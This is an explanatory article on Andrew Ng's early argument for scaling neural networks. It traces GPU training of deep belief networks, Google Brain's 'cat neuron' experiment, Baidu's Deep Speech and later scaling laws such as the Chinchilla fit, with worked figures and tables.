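# Andrew Ng's early case for scale in deep learning: GPUs, Google Brain and data

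## Why did Andrew Ng think, around 2009, that neural networks should be much larger?

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist at Stanford University who founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and was later chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. From about 2008 he argued that neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, would improve if researchers made them much larger and trained them on much more data.

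A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many multiplications. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits might take in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel, and have 100 "units" in the middle. Each unit has its own multiplier for every pixel. It multiplies each pixel's number by that multiplier, adds up the results and converts the total into an output between 0 and 1. Ten final units, one for each digit, do the same with those 100 outputs, and the unit with the highest output gives the network's answer. The multipliers are the network's parameters. This network has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 of them, not counting a constant that each unit usually adds to its total. Ng often counts connections instead, which gives the same number unless several connections share one parameter.

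The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds in a picture of a 7, compares the output with the right answer, slightly adjusts every parameter to shrink the error, and repeats this over many thousands of pictures. This is supervised learning, because every picture comes with a label. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. For instance, the network might learn to rebuild each picture from the outputs of its 100 middle units, which it can only do well if those units come to respond to things that recur in pictures, such as pen strokes. A researcher can then train a simple classifier on those outputs with only a few labels. In deep learning, the network has several layers of units.

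Ng's group worked mostly on unsupervised learning, partly because of an argument that Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto neural-network researcher, sketched for him on a napkin in about 2005. Ng retold it in the *Andrew Ng* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The brain has about 10^14 connections and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so if each connection stores a single bit, a person has to learn 10^5 bits per second. No parent supplies labels at that rate, so most learning must come from unlabelled experience. Ng calls the argument crude, and he now says his team was wrong to emphasise unsupervised learning so much early on. But the argument led him towards larger networks, because unlabelled pictures were plentiful and computing power was scarce.

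### Small networks and new algorithms

The deep belief network, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2006, was a leading unsupervised model of the time. It is a stack of layers that researchers train one at a time, from the pixels up. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) looked through recent papers and found networks with 1.6 million parameters for digit images, 2.6 million for document search, 3 million for text and 3.8 million for faces. They wanted 100 million, about 26 times the largest of these. They warned that the comparison was rough and that these applications may not have used the largest models possible, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

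Few researchers were focused on network size. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) observed in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* that most work since 2006 had gone into new training algorithms for single layers. Large datasets also met with little enthusiasm. When Fei-Fei Li was building ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

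Ng remembers similar discouragement. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that senior friends in the field called scaling a "bad career move" and pointed him to the new architectures that others were building. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter in his newsletter dated 18 December 2024, he writes that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, another leading neural-network researcher, advised him to invent algorithms instead of betting on scale. These are Ng's own recollections from long after the bet had paid off, and they may make the disagreement sound starker than it was. Coates and colleagues wrote that it was already "widely held" that larger sets of features tend to work better, so Ng's friends probably doubted only whether size deserved a researcher's main effort.

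### Why ordinary processors could not do it

Even people who agreed with Ng had a practical problem, because training a large network took weeks. The 2009 paper is about that problem, which is caused by the way a deep belief network learns.

Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has visible units (the pixels, in the lowest layer) and hidden units, with a weight $w_{ij}$ on the connection between visible unit $i$ and hidden unit $j$. Given an image, each hidden unit switches on with a probability that depends on its weighted sum of the pixels. The process also runs backwards, so that the hidden units generate an image. Training compares the real images with the generated ones:

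$$w_{ij} := w_{ij} + \eta\,(\langle x_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle x_i h_j\rangle_{\text{sample}})$$

The first term in the brackets is how often the pixel and the hidden unit are on together when the machine is given a real image. The second is how often they are on together when it uses an image it has generated. The step size, η, is small. If the two terms are 80% and 50%, and η is 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.03. Once the generated images match the real ones, the terms cancel and the weight stops changing.

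The generated images depend on the current weights, so each update has to wait for the one before it. Raina and colleagues updated the weights after every 192 examples, so a million examples required about 5,200 updates. The usual way to use many processors, which Ng had worked on in 2006, is to give each one a share of the examples and add up the results centrally. That suits simpler methods such as logistic regression. But training with generated images relies on thousands of small successive corrections, which this approach would merge into a few large ones.

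The alternative is to split the work within a single update. The largest machine in the paper had 4,096 visible and 11,008 hidden units, which gave it 45 million weights. Passing one image through it takes 45 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another.

A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip for drawing 3-D scenes, does this sort of work well. The team used an Nvidia GTX 280, an ordinary graphics card with 240 cores in 30 groups of eight. The programmer divides a job into blocks and each block into threads. Each block runs on one group of cores, with its threads spread across those cores. To determine which units switch on, for example, the program assigns each training example to a block and each unit of that example to a thread. Thousands of threads can be active at once, so some compute while others wait for memory. The team used ready-made GPU software for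 the large matrix multiplications.

The bottleneck is moving data between the computer's main memory and the card. The team timed the multiplication of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices at about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was arithmetic and the rest was data transfer. Sending 25 such jobs at once could raise the share of arithmetic to as much as 25%. The team therefore kept all the parameters in the card's memory throughout training and sent the examples over only occasionally, in large batches. At four bytes each, 45 million parameters take up about 180 megabytes of the card's one gigabyte.

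Here is how long a million training examples took for machines of four sizes, with parameter counts worked out from the numbers of units:

| Visible × hidden units | Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9× |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2× |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0× |
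| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6× |

Training the largest Boltzmann machine on a million examples took almost 35 hours on the CPU and 29 minutes on the GPU. The team wanted to use tens of millions of examples, and even ten million would have taken two weeks on the CPU, compared with under five hours on the GPU.

The 72.6-fold speedup depended on the size of the network. At about four million parameters, roughly the size that people were already publishing, the GPU was only 16 times faster than the CPU. Raina and colleagues attribute the higher figures to the GPU's more efficient handling of large matrices, but their timings show that this was the smaller factor. Between 4.2 and 36.9 million parameters, the GPU's time per parameter fell by about 15%, while the CPU's more than tripled, so much of the headline speedup came from the CPU becoming less efficient. This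 hardly mattered for Ng's purposes, since he wanted to train large networks.

Other models sped up less. In one variant, each overlapping patch of the image connects to its own group of hidden units. This requires many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones, and the speedup was about 10-fold. The layout allowed a four-layer network with 96 million parameters, and the team estimated that training time for a network of about that size fell from several weeks to around a day. They also tried sparse coding, which describes each image patch as a mixture of a few building blocks chosen from 1,024. They redesigned the algorithm so that each thread computes the best amount of one block while holding the others fixed, and got a 5- to 15-fold speedup.

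### Speed is not accuracy

None of these figures measures how well the networks worked, and the paper does not test whether a machine with 45 million parameters recognises images better than one with four million. The team conjectured that larger models or more data "might produce very significant performance benefits". In support, they cited earlier work at Stanford, which had found that sparse coding reproduces a selective response called end-stopping only when the model is large. Their main analogy came from language.

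In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four simple learning algorithms to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, a thousand times more than anyone had used on the problem. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data and was still rising at a billion words. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between algorithms and data. Ng was making a similar argument eight years later.

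This is weaker evidence for large unsupervised networks than it looks. Banko and Brill set out to vary the amount of data, not the size of the model, and the data was all correctly labelled, since well-edited text already contains the right word. They also tried letting their classifiers label extra text automatically. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million correctly labelled words to 97.2% after they added 100 million automatically labelled words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. Automatic labelling differs from the feature learning that Ng's group was doing, but the result gives little support to the view that more unlabelled data will always help.

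### Other groups with graphics cards

Ng's group was not the first to train neural networks on GPUs. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits over three times faster than on a CPU. They already kept the weights on the card and sent it the examples in groups of 1,000. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, got a 3.1- to 4.1-fold speedup for convolutional networks, which reuse a small set of weights across an image. Raina and colleagues cite the 2006 paper. Both earlier teams had to write their calculations as instructions for colouring pixels. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards, which made the work much easier.

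Several groups then began using GPUs at about the same time. Ng recalls presenting his group's GPU work at NeurIPS in 2008; Ian Goodfellow, then an undergraduate, had built him his first GPU server. At Bonn, Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported speedups of 95 to 115 times in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, although they compared the card with a program running on a single CPU core. In Toronto, Hinton's group bought its first Nvidia cards in 2009 and saw 30-fold speedups. The department's IT director credits "preliminary work elsewhere" for the idea but does not say whose (DiMarco (2023), in *Research Computing at Computer Science Toronto and the Rise of AI*). The Stanford group could fairly claim novelty for the size of its deep belief networks, which were at least ten times larger than any in print.

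A group in Lugano did measure accuracy, on the same model of graphics card. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used plain supervised training and made extra data by distorting the training images. Their smallest network, with 1.34 million weights, reached a best test error of 0.44%, and their largest, with 12.11 million, reached 0.32%, a difference of 12 digits in 10,000. More weights did not always help, because a network with nine equal hidden layers and 8.86 million weights got 0.43%, worse than a shallower one with 3.26 million. Even so, Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", so Ng was less alone in his view than his recollections suggest.

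### The chart that persuaded him

Ng's own evidence on accuracy came a little later, in a chart that Adam Coates and Honglak Lee made in his group. He reproduces the chart in his 2024 letter and recalls presenting it in 2010. He writes that if he had to pick a single reason for starting Google Brain, it would be this chart.

The evidence comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that Coates and colleagues published in 2011. Their system learns a set of "features", or patterns to look for, from random patches of the images without using labels. It then checks every patch of an image against those features, adds up the responses over each quarter of the image, and passes the totals to a simple classifier trained with labels. The team tried four ways of learning the features: sparse autoencoders (networks that rebuild their input), sparse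 restricted Boltzmann machines, K-means clustering and Gaussian mixtures. They varied the number of features from 100 to 1,600, except for Gaussian mixtures, which became too slow beyond 800. Accuracy generally rose with the number of features for all four methods.

K-means, the simplest of them, scored highest. It sorts patches into groups around a set of average patches and needs almost no tuning. With 1,600 features it scored 77.9% on the test images, a point below the 78.9% of a two-layer convolutional deep belief network. The team then raised the number of features to 4,000, beyond the range of the chart, and got 79.6%, better than any published result at the time. Ng's talk slides (2013) list two systems that soon beat this record, a 2011 one from Cireşan's group with 80.5% and another from Stanford with 82.0%.

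This understandably impressed him, since a crude method had beaten sophisticated ones mainly by being bigger. But the same experiments show that other design choices also mattered a great deal. The team turned the K-means groups into features in two ways. One records only which average patch is nearest, while the other gives a graded score to every average patch that is closer than usual. With 1,600 features, the first scored 68.6% and the second 77.9%. That 9.3-point gap is much larger than the 1.7 points gained by going from 1,600 features to 4,000. Checking patches at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered the score by 3 points or more.

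The chart also varies only the width of a single layer, so it doesn't show whether adding layers or data helps. The team did get a hint about data from STL-10, which has only 100 labelled images per class. The 1,600-feature system scored 51.5% on it, and the team attributed the drop to the shortage of labels.

The networks were also tiny. Each feature covered a patch of 6 by 6 pixels in three colours, or 108 numbers, so a network with 1,600 features had about 173,000 learned weights and one with 4,000 had about 432,000. Raina and colleagues had already timed a model a hundred times larger than that on a single graphics card.

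## What did Google Brain's "cat" experiment show about scale?

Ng took Coates's chart to Google, which had far more computing power than his lab at Stanford. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says he pitched a deep-learning project there with Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford roboticist who had founded Google X, the company's lab for long-shot ideas.

Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, recalls running into Ng in a Google kitchen and hearing that Ng's students were getting good results on speech, according to *A 15-Year Whirlwind Tour of How Modern AI Models Came to Be*, TeamDay's summary of one of Dean's talks. Dean replied that they should train really big networks. An online profile, *Jeff Dean*, adds that Ng was then spending a day a week at Google X. Both stories can be true, since Ng could have pitched the project to management and also talked Dean into joining.

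In *Andrew Ng with Quoc Le*, an interview on Ng's teaching site, Quoc Le recalls becoming the project's first intern around April 2011, when he was Ng's PhD student. TeamDay's date of 2012 for the meeting is therefore too late. Ng had told him the aim was to make deep learning a hundred or a thousand times bigger. Le liked the idea because only more data and more computing power had made much difference in his own experiments.

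The project's best-known result comes from *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), by Le, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Rajat Monga, Matthieu Devin, Kai Chen, Greg Corrado, Dean and Ng. They tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures.

Hinton's napkin argument helps explain why the Google Brain team avoided labels. A label that picks one of 20,000 categories carries at most about 14 bits, so a brain that has to learn 10^5 bits per second would need about 7,000 labels per second. Similarly, a network with a billion parameters has a billion bits to learn, at one bit per parameter, and ten million labels would supply only about 140 million. By contrast, a single unlabelled colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers.

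### How the network learned

The team took one frame of that size from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Their network is an autoencoder, so it learns by rebuilding its input. It has nine layers, arranged as three stages of three layers:

- In the filtering layer, each unit computes a weighted sum over a small window, which is 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage.
- In the pooling layer, each unit combines a 5 by 5 neighbourhood of filter outputs by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
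- The normalisation layer subtracts the local average from each output and divides by the local variation, so that high-contrast areas don't dominate.

Only the filtering layers learn, so this nine-layer network has three layers of adjustable weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \left( \lVert W_2W_1^{T}x^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j(W_1^{T}x^{(i)})^2}\right)$$

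Here $x^{(i)}$ is a picture (or the output of the stage below), $W_1$ holds the filters, $W_2$ holds the weights that rebuild the input, and $H_j$ selects the filters in pool $j$. The first term is the error in the rebuilt input. The second term adds up the outputs of the pooling units, with λ set to 0.1 and ε a small constant.

Suppose two filters respond to a picture with outputs of 3 and 4. In separate pools they add 3 + 4 = 7 to the second sum, but in the same pool they add only √(9 + 16) = 5. Training therefore favours filters that respond to the same pictures as their neighbours in a pool. Grouping similar filters also makes the pool tolerant of small changes. If the pattern shifts and the outputs become 4 and 3, the pool still gives 5. Over three stages, a unit can learn to respond to a face in a range of positions and sizes.

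Most image networks reuse the same filters across the whole picture. The "cat" network learns separate filters for each place, so each of its roughly one billion connections has its own parameter. Le and colleagues compared that figure with about 10 million in other large networks, although Ng's group had already built one with 96 million in 2009.

### A thousand machines

A billion parameters take up four gigabytes, four times the memory of the graphics card that Ng's group used in 2009. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) gives limited GPU memory as a reason for using clusters of ordinary processors instead, and describes the software, DistBelief. According to TeamDay, it got that name partly because people didn't believe it would work.

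DistBelief splits both the network and the pictures across machines. Each unit takes input from only a small window of the picture, so the software can give each region to a different machine, and the machines only have to exchange values near the borders. One copy of the cat network occupied 169 machines. Five copies ran at once, each on its own fifth of the pictures. A copy fetches the latest parameters from a set of "parameter servers", processes 100 pictures, works out how each parameter should change and sends those changes back.

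The copies don't wait for each other, so a copy often corrects parameters that another has already altered. This loosens the one-at-a-time rule that held back the 2009 work. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that little theory showed this was safe, but it worked very well in practice. Training the cat network took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores.

As with GPUs, the benefit of adding machines depended on the size of the network. Dean and colleagues found that a network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. A speech network with 42 million parameters was fastest on eight machines, where it ran at 2.2 times its speed on one, and it slowed down on more than eight.

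### Finding the cat neuron

The network learned without labels, but the team needed labeled pictures to find out what it had learned. To test for faces, they used 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest output, classifying a picture as a face if the output was above the threshold. The "face neuron" is the one that was most accurate at its best threshold. They found the "cat neuron" in the same way, using 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures.

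The famous blurry cat is the picture that activates this neuron most strongly. The team computed it by adjusting the pixels to maximise the neuron's output while keeping the picture's overall intensity fixed. Ng remembers Le calling him over to see it on his screen.

Here are the scores from the conference version of the paper:

| Best detector found in | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
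| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| The same network before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| 100,000 simple linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| K-means | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Full network without normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

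Some figures vary slightly within the paper and between versions, though this doesn't affect the conclusions. For example, the cat score is 74.6% in one place, and in a later version Le and colleagues count 22,000 ImageNet categories instead of 20,000.

The cat neuron misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures, so it is a poor cat detector for practical use. The reported scores are also slightly inflated, because the team chose the neuron and the threshold using the same pictures they tested on. With tens of thousands of test pictures, this probably adds at most one percentage point, and the simpler detectors had a similar advantage.

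The most convincing control showed that the face neuron came from seeing faces. The team discarded every training picture in which a standard face detector found a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's score on faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, below that of the best linear filter.

### Was it the computing power?

The week the paper came out, a Google employee wrote on his blog that it had convinced him that "raw computation is now the key limiting factor for machine learning" (Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*). The table gives little support for this. K-means and the ordinary autoencoders also had 1,000 machines for three days, and on faces they did worse than the best linear filter, although K-means had to use pictures shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. Removing the normalisation layers, which have no learned parameters, lowered the full network's score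 by 3 points on faces and about 5 on cats.

No experiment in the paper systematically varied the overall size of the network. In the closest test, the team raised the number of "maps", or parallel sets of filters, from 6 to 10. This made the network larger, but its accuracy on faces hardly changed. To extend the line on Coates's chart, the team would have had to train versions with, say, 10 million, 100 million and a billion parameters on the same pictures.

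Another experiment from Ng's group used far less computing power. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012) cut 57 million small grey patches from YouTube thumbnails. They ran K-means on the patches in two layers and grouped similar features after each layer. This took three days on 30 machines with 240 cores in total, about a sixty-seventh as many cores as Google used. Their best face feature scored 86% on a measure that combines how many faces a detector finds with how often it is right, compared with 77% for a linear classifier trained on labelled faces.

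K-means failed in Google's comparison but worked for Coates and colleagues, probably because they applied it in layers. When they ran it directly on whole patches, it reached only 64%, even though they gave it pictures with a higher concentration of faces. They concluded that "almost any highly scalable implementation" of the existing ideas would find such features. This is an argument against needing 16,000 cores, but not against large networks, since their own had about 300 million learned weights in its second layer.

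### Labels did most of the work on ImageNet

Le and colleagues also tested their approach on ImageNet, where they could compare it with other systems. They trained a network on unlabelled pictures from YouTube and ImageNet, added a classifier for each category on top, and then adjusted the whole network using ImageNet's labels. This took a week on 2,000 machines. According to Dean and colleagues, the ImageNet network had 1.7 billion parameters.

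Google Brain's network classified 15.8% of pictures correctly when choosing among about 20,000 categories. The best earlier system got 9.3%, so this was a 70% relative improvement. Random guessing would get 0.005%.

As a control, the team trained the same kind of network from random weights on only the labelled pictures, and it got 13.6%. So 4.3 of the 6.5 points came without unsupervised pretraining, which added the other 2.2. This also counts against the napkin argument. Half of ImageNet's 16 million pictures were used for training, and the network learned a good deal from their labels, even though these carry only about 115 million bits, far too few to set more than a billion parameters one by one.

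The 4.3 points don't cleanly measure the effect of scale either, because the earlier record belonged to a completely different kind of system. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the previous best accuracy was 16.7%, which another team achieved with hand-designed features. Despite its size, Google's network scored below that without pretraining, at 16.1%, and reached 19.2% with it.

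### A larger network that did worse

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) in Ng's Stanford group repeated the cat experiment on servers with four GPUs each. Their main obstacle was communication between machines, because a GPU could compute the changes to 250 million parameters in milliseconds per picture, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. They bought faster network hardware, split each picture among the GPUs as DistBelief had split it among machines, and trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters on three servers in a couple of days.

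Its best face neuron scored 88.2%, better than Google's 81.7%, while its best cat neuron scored 73.0%, slightly worse than Google's. The setups differed in several ways, including the use of video thumbnails instead of random frames, so the extra parameters may not explain the improvement on faces.

The group then used all 16 servers to train a network with 11.2 billion parameters on the same 10 million pictures:

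| | 1.8 billion parameters | 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The larger network was worse at all three, which surprised Coates and colleagues. Adjusting the settings helped slightly, and they suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms. They had kept Google's design almost unchanged and had not retuned the pooling.

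This result comes from one large network, trained on no more data than the smaller one, so it can't show that increasing scale had stopped helping. The test may also be unfair to large networks, because it scores only the best neuron, and a larger network could spread information about faces over many. More fundamentally, the network was trained to rebuild pictures, and getting better at that need not produce a better face neuron. When Coates and colleagues trained all the layers of a network together, it got better at its training task but no better at detecting objects.

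### A much smaller network wins

In the autumn of 2012 a team in Toronto did far better on ImageNet with a much smaller network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network, now known as AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, ran on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards and learned entirely from labels. Most of the paper concerns a 1,000-category version of ImageNet, but the team also tested a variant with one more layer on the 10,000-category set that Google had used. This variant classified 32.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with Google's 19.2%.

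Both teams trained on half of the pictures and tested on the rest, but they split them differently. Both reported that the choice of split makes little difference, and it could hardly account for 13 points. The parameter counts are harder to compare. The 10,000-category variant of AlexNet needed about ten times as many outputs, so it probably had closer to 100 million parameters. AlexNet also reuses its filters across the picture, so it does much more computation per parameter than Google's network did. Even so, AlexNet used far less hardware, two graphics cards rather than 2,000 machines.

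Better methods explain much of the gap. One was dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The Google employee who had been impressed by the cat paper mentioned dropout in a footnote to the same blog post, after hearing Hinton present it the day before.

AlexNet beat Google Brain's original approach of training a huge network mostly on unlabelled pictures, but this was hardly a defeat for scale. AlexNet was itself large by the standards of supervised learning, and Krizhevsky and colleagues expected it to improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

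On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Ng said that his group had been wrong about the early importance of unsupervised learning and right about the importance of scale. In his interview with Le, he says that almost everyone in the field overestimated what unsupervised learning would do in the short term, although it later succeeded with language. The ImageNet results support his view of unsupervised learning, since pretraining added two or three points while a better supervised network added 13. They are much weaker evidence for his view of scale. The chart that Ng brought to Google was better evidence for that than the billion-parameter network he built there, because Coates had held the method fixed and changed the size.

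## What does the rocket analogy claim about models and data, and did it hold up?

By 2015 Ng was Baidu's chief scientist and had a simpler way to make the case for scale. Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, a Fortune interview, quotes him comparing progress in machine learning to building a rocket, which needs a huge engine and a lot of fuel. A rocket with a lot of fuel but a small engine probably won't leave the ground, and one with a huge engine but very little fuel probably won't reach orbit.

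In that interview, Ng compares the computer to a rocket's engine and data to its fuel. In a talk the same year, he instead uses the engine to stand for the neural network and the fuel for labelled data. The claims differ slightly, because a bigger computer can also be used to run more data through a small network. Later experiments tested the talk's version, which is more specific.

Ng told Fortune that this was "an unpopular opinion in academia". He added that the supply of data had outpaced computers over the previous decade, but that computers were now catching up and in some cases overtaking it.

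### The curve and the slide

In *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*, a lecture from his Baidu years, Ng drew the chart behind the analogy. It plots performance against the amount of data. Older algorithms such as logistic regression improve at first and then level off. A small neural network does a little better, a medium one does better still, and a large one keeps improving. Ng said that where data is scarce, the order of the curves isn't well defined, and whoever puts the most work into designing features by hand may get the best results.

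The chart is a sketch without measurements, but the same lecture turned it into a practical routine. Suppose people get 1% of examples wrong. If a network gets 5% of its training examples wrong, it hasn't learned even those well enough, and the usual remedy is a bigger network or longer training. If it gets 1% of the training examples wrong but 5% of new ones, it has fitted the training examples too closely, and more data should help.

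A slide in his 2015 talk also listed network sizes of 1 million connections in 2007, 10 million in 2008, 1 billion in 2011 and 100 billion in 2015. That is a 100,000-fold increase in eight years, or a doubling about every six months.

This is weak evidence for a trend. Ng chose the four points, and other points would give different rates. His 2009 GPU paper already had a network with 96 million parameters. If that replaces the 2008 figure, size doubles every 3.6 months until 2009 and every seven months afterwards. AlexNet, with only 60 million parameters in 2012, would be far below the line.

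The number of connections also doesn't measure computing power, which depends on how many examples the network processes as well. It may not even match the number of parameters. Baidu's speech network had "almost 5 billion connections" for a typical recording, but it reused the same weights at every moment of the recording, and its layer sizes imply only about 45 million parameters. If the slide's 100 billion counts connections in this way, its last step is much less impressive than it looks. The slide also shows only size, not performance, and the 11-billion-parameter network from Ng's group did worse than a smaller one trained on the same pictures.

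### Deep Speech

That speech network was Deep Speech, which Ng's lab at Baidu published in December 2014. It takes in a recording and gives a probability for each letter at each moment, without the hand-designed stages of older speech recognisers. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) used three existing collections of transcribed speech, with 80, 300 and 2,000 hours, and collected another 5,000 hours from 9,600 speakers.

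The team then expanded this data by mixing in background noise. The network might memorise ten hours of looped noise and subtract it, so they layered many short clips from public videos instead. The network went through the speech 15 to 20 times with new noise each time, which the team counted as more than 100,000 hours of new data. That figure overstates how much there was to learn, because the words and voices still came from the same 7,000 hours or so.

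The paper's results on a standard test of telephone conversations include an older-style system from Ng's Stanford group, which used a neural network for only one stage of the process. These are the percentages of words that each system got wrong:

| | Trained on 300 hours | Trained on 2,000 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Older-style system | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| Deep Speech | 25.9% | 16.0% |

This looks a lot like Ng's chart. Deep Speech was worse with little data and better with a lot, while the older design barely improved. But more than the amount of data changed. The older system's 2,000 hours replaced the original 300, which came from the same source as half of the test, whereas Deep Speech trained on both sets. The 300-hour version of Deep Speech was also a single network with about 28 million parameters, going by its layer sizes, while the 2,300-hour version averaged four networks with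 about 35 million each. The drop from 25.9% to 16.0% therefore reflects both a larger model (the engine) and more data (the fuel), and doesn't show how much each contributed.

Hannun and colleagues ran one test that isolated the effect of the data. They trained one network on 5,000 hours of plain speech and another on the same speech with added noise. Training with the added noise cut the error on noisy recordings from 28.7% to 22.6%, but made almost no difference on clean ones (9.2% against 9.0%). So the extra data helped where it resembled the test recordings, which is a narrower claim than "more data helps".

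### Measuring the curve

Baidu researchers later measured the relationship Ng had sketched, using about 50 years of GPU time. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on growing portions of several datasets. For speech they used the successor to Deep Speech, which Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues described in *Deep Speech 2* (2015). A version with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A version with 87 million kept improving with much more audio, which is consistent with Ng's chart.

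When the team let the network grow along with the data, the error followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in data multiplied the error by the same factor. By their exponents, ten times more data halves the error in speech recognition and cuts it by about a quarter in translation. For models that predict the next word, it lowers the loss (a measure of how badly they predict) by only 14%. Better designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. The best network size also grew more slowly than the data, so the best word model for ten times as much text was about five times larger.

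Hestness and colleagues also found something like a rocket that doesn't leave the ground. Their ImageNet networks did no better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category.

### From a curve to a formula

Language models changed the kind of data used, the fuel in the analogy. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which is already in the text, so nobody has to label the text. Researchers then asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text.

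Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave an influential answer in 2020. With ten times the computing power, they advised, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. Training normally makes smaller adjustments towards the end, and Kaplan's team had judged short runs by the halfway results of long ones, before the adjustments had shrunk. This made training on less data look less effective than it is. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model and data should grow in equal proportion. They also fitted a formula:

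$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect model, which isn't zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

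In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. N^α is about 1,350, so limited size costs 482/1,350 = 0.357. D^β is about 5,863, so limited data costs 2,085/5,863 = 0.356. Adding E gives a loss of 2.530. A model ten times larger divides the first cost by 10^0.3478, or 2.23, which saves 0.197. Ten times more data divides the second cost by 2.32, which saves 0.202. Here are some other combinations, taking training compute as proportional to N × D:

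| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1× | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 10× | 2.333 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 10× | 2.328 |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 10× | 2.290 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 100× | 2.245 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100× | 2.131 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | Unlimited | 2.173 |

The rocket analogy gets the main point right. For the same computing power, enlarging both the model and the dataset works better than enlarging only one. Even an infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens would do worse than a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens.

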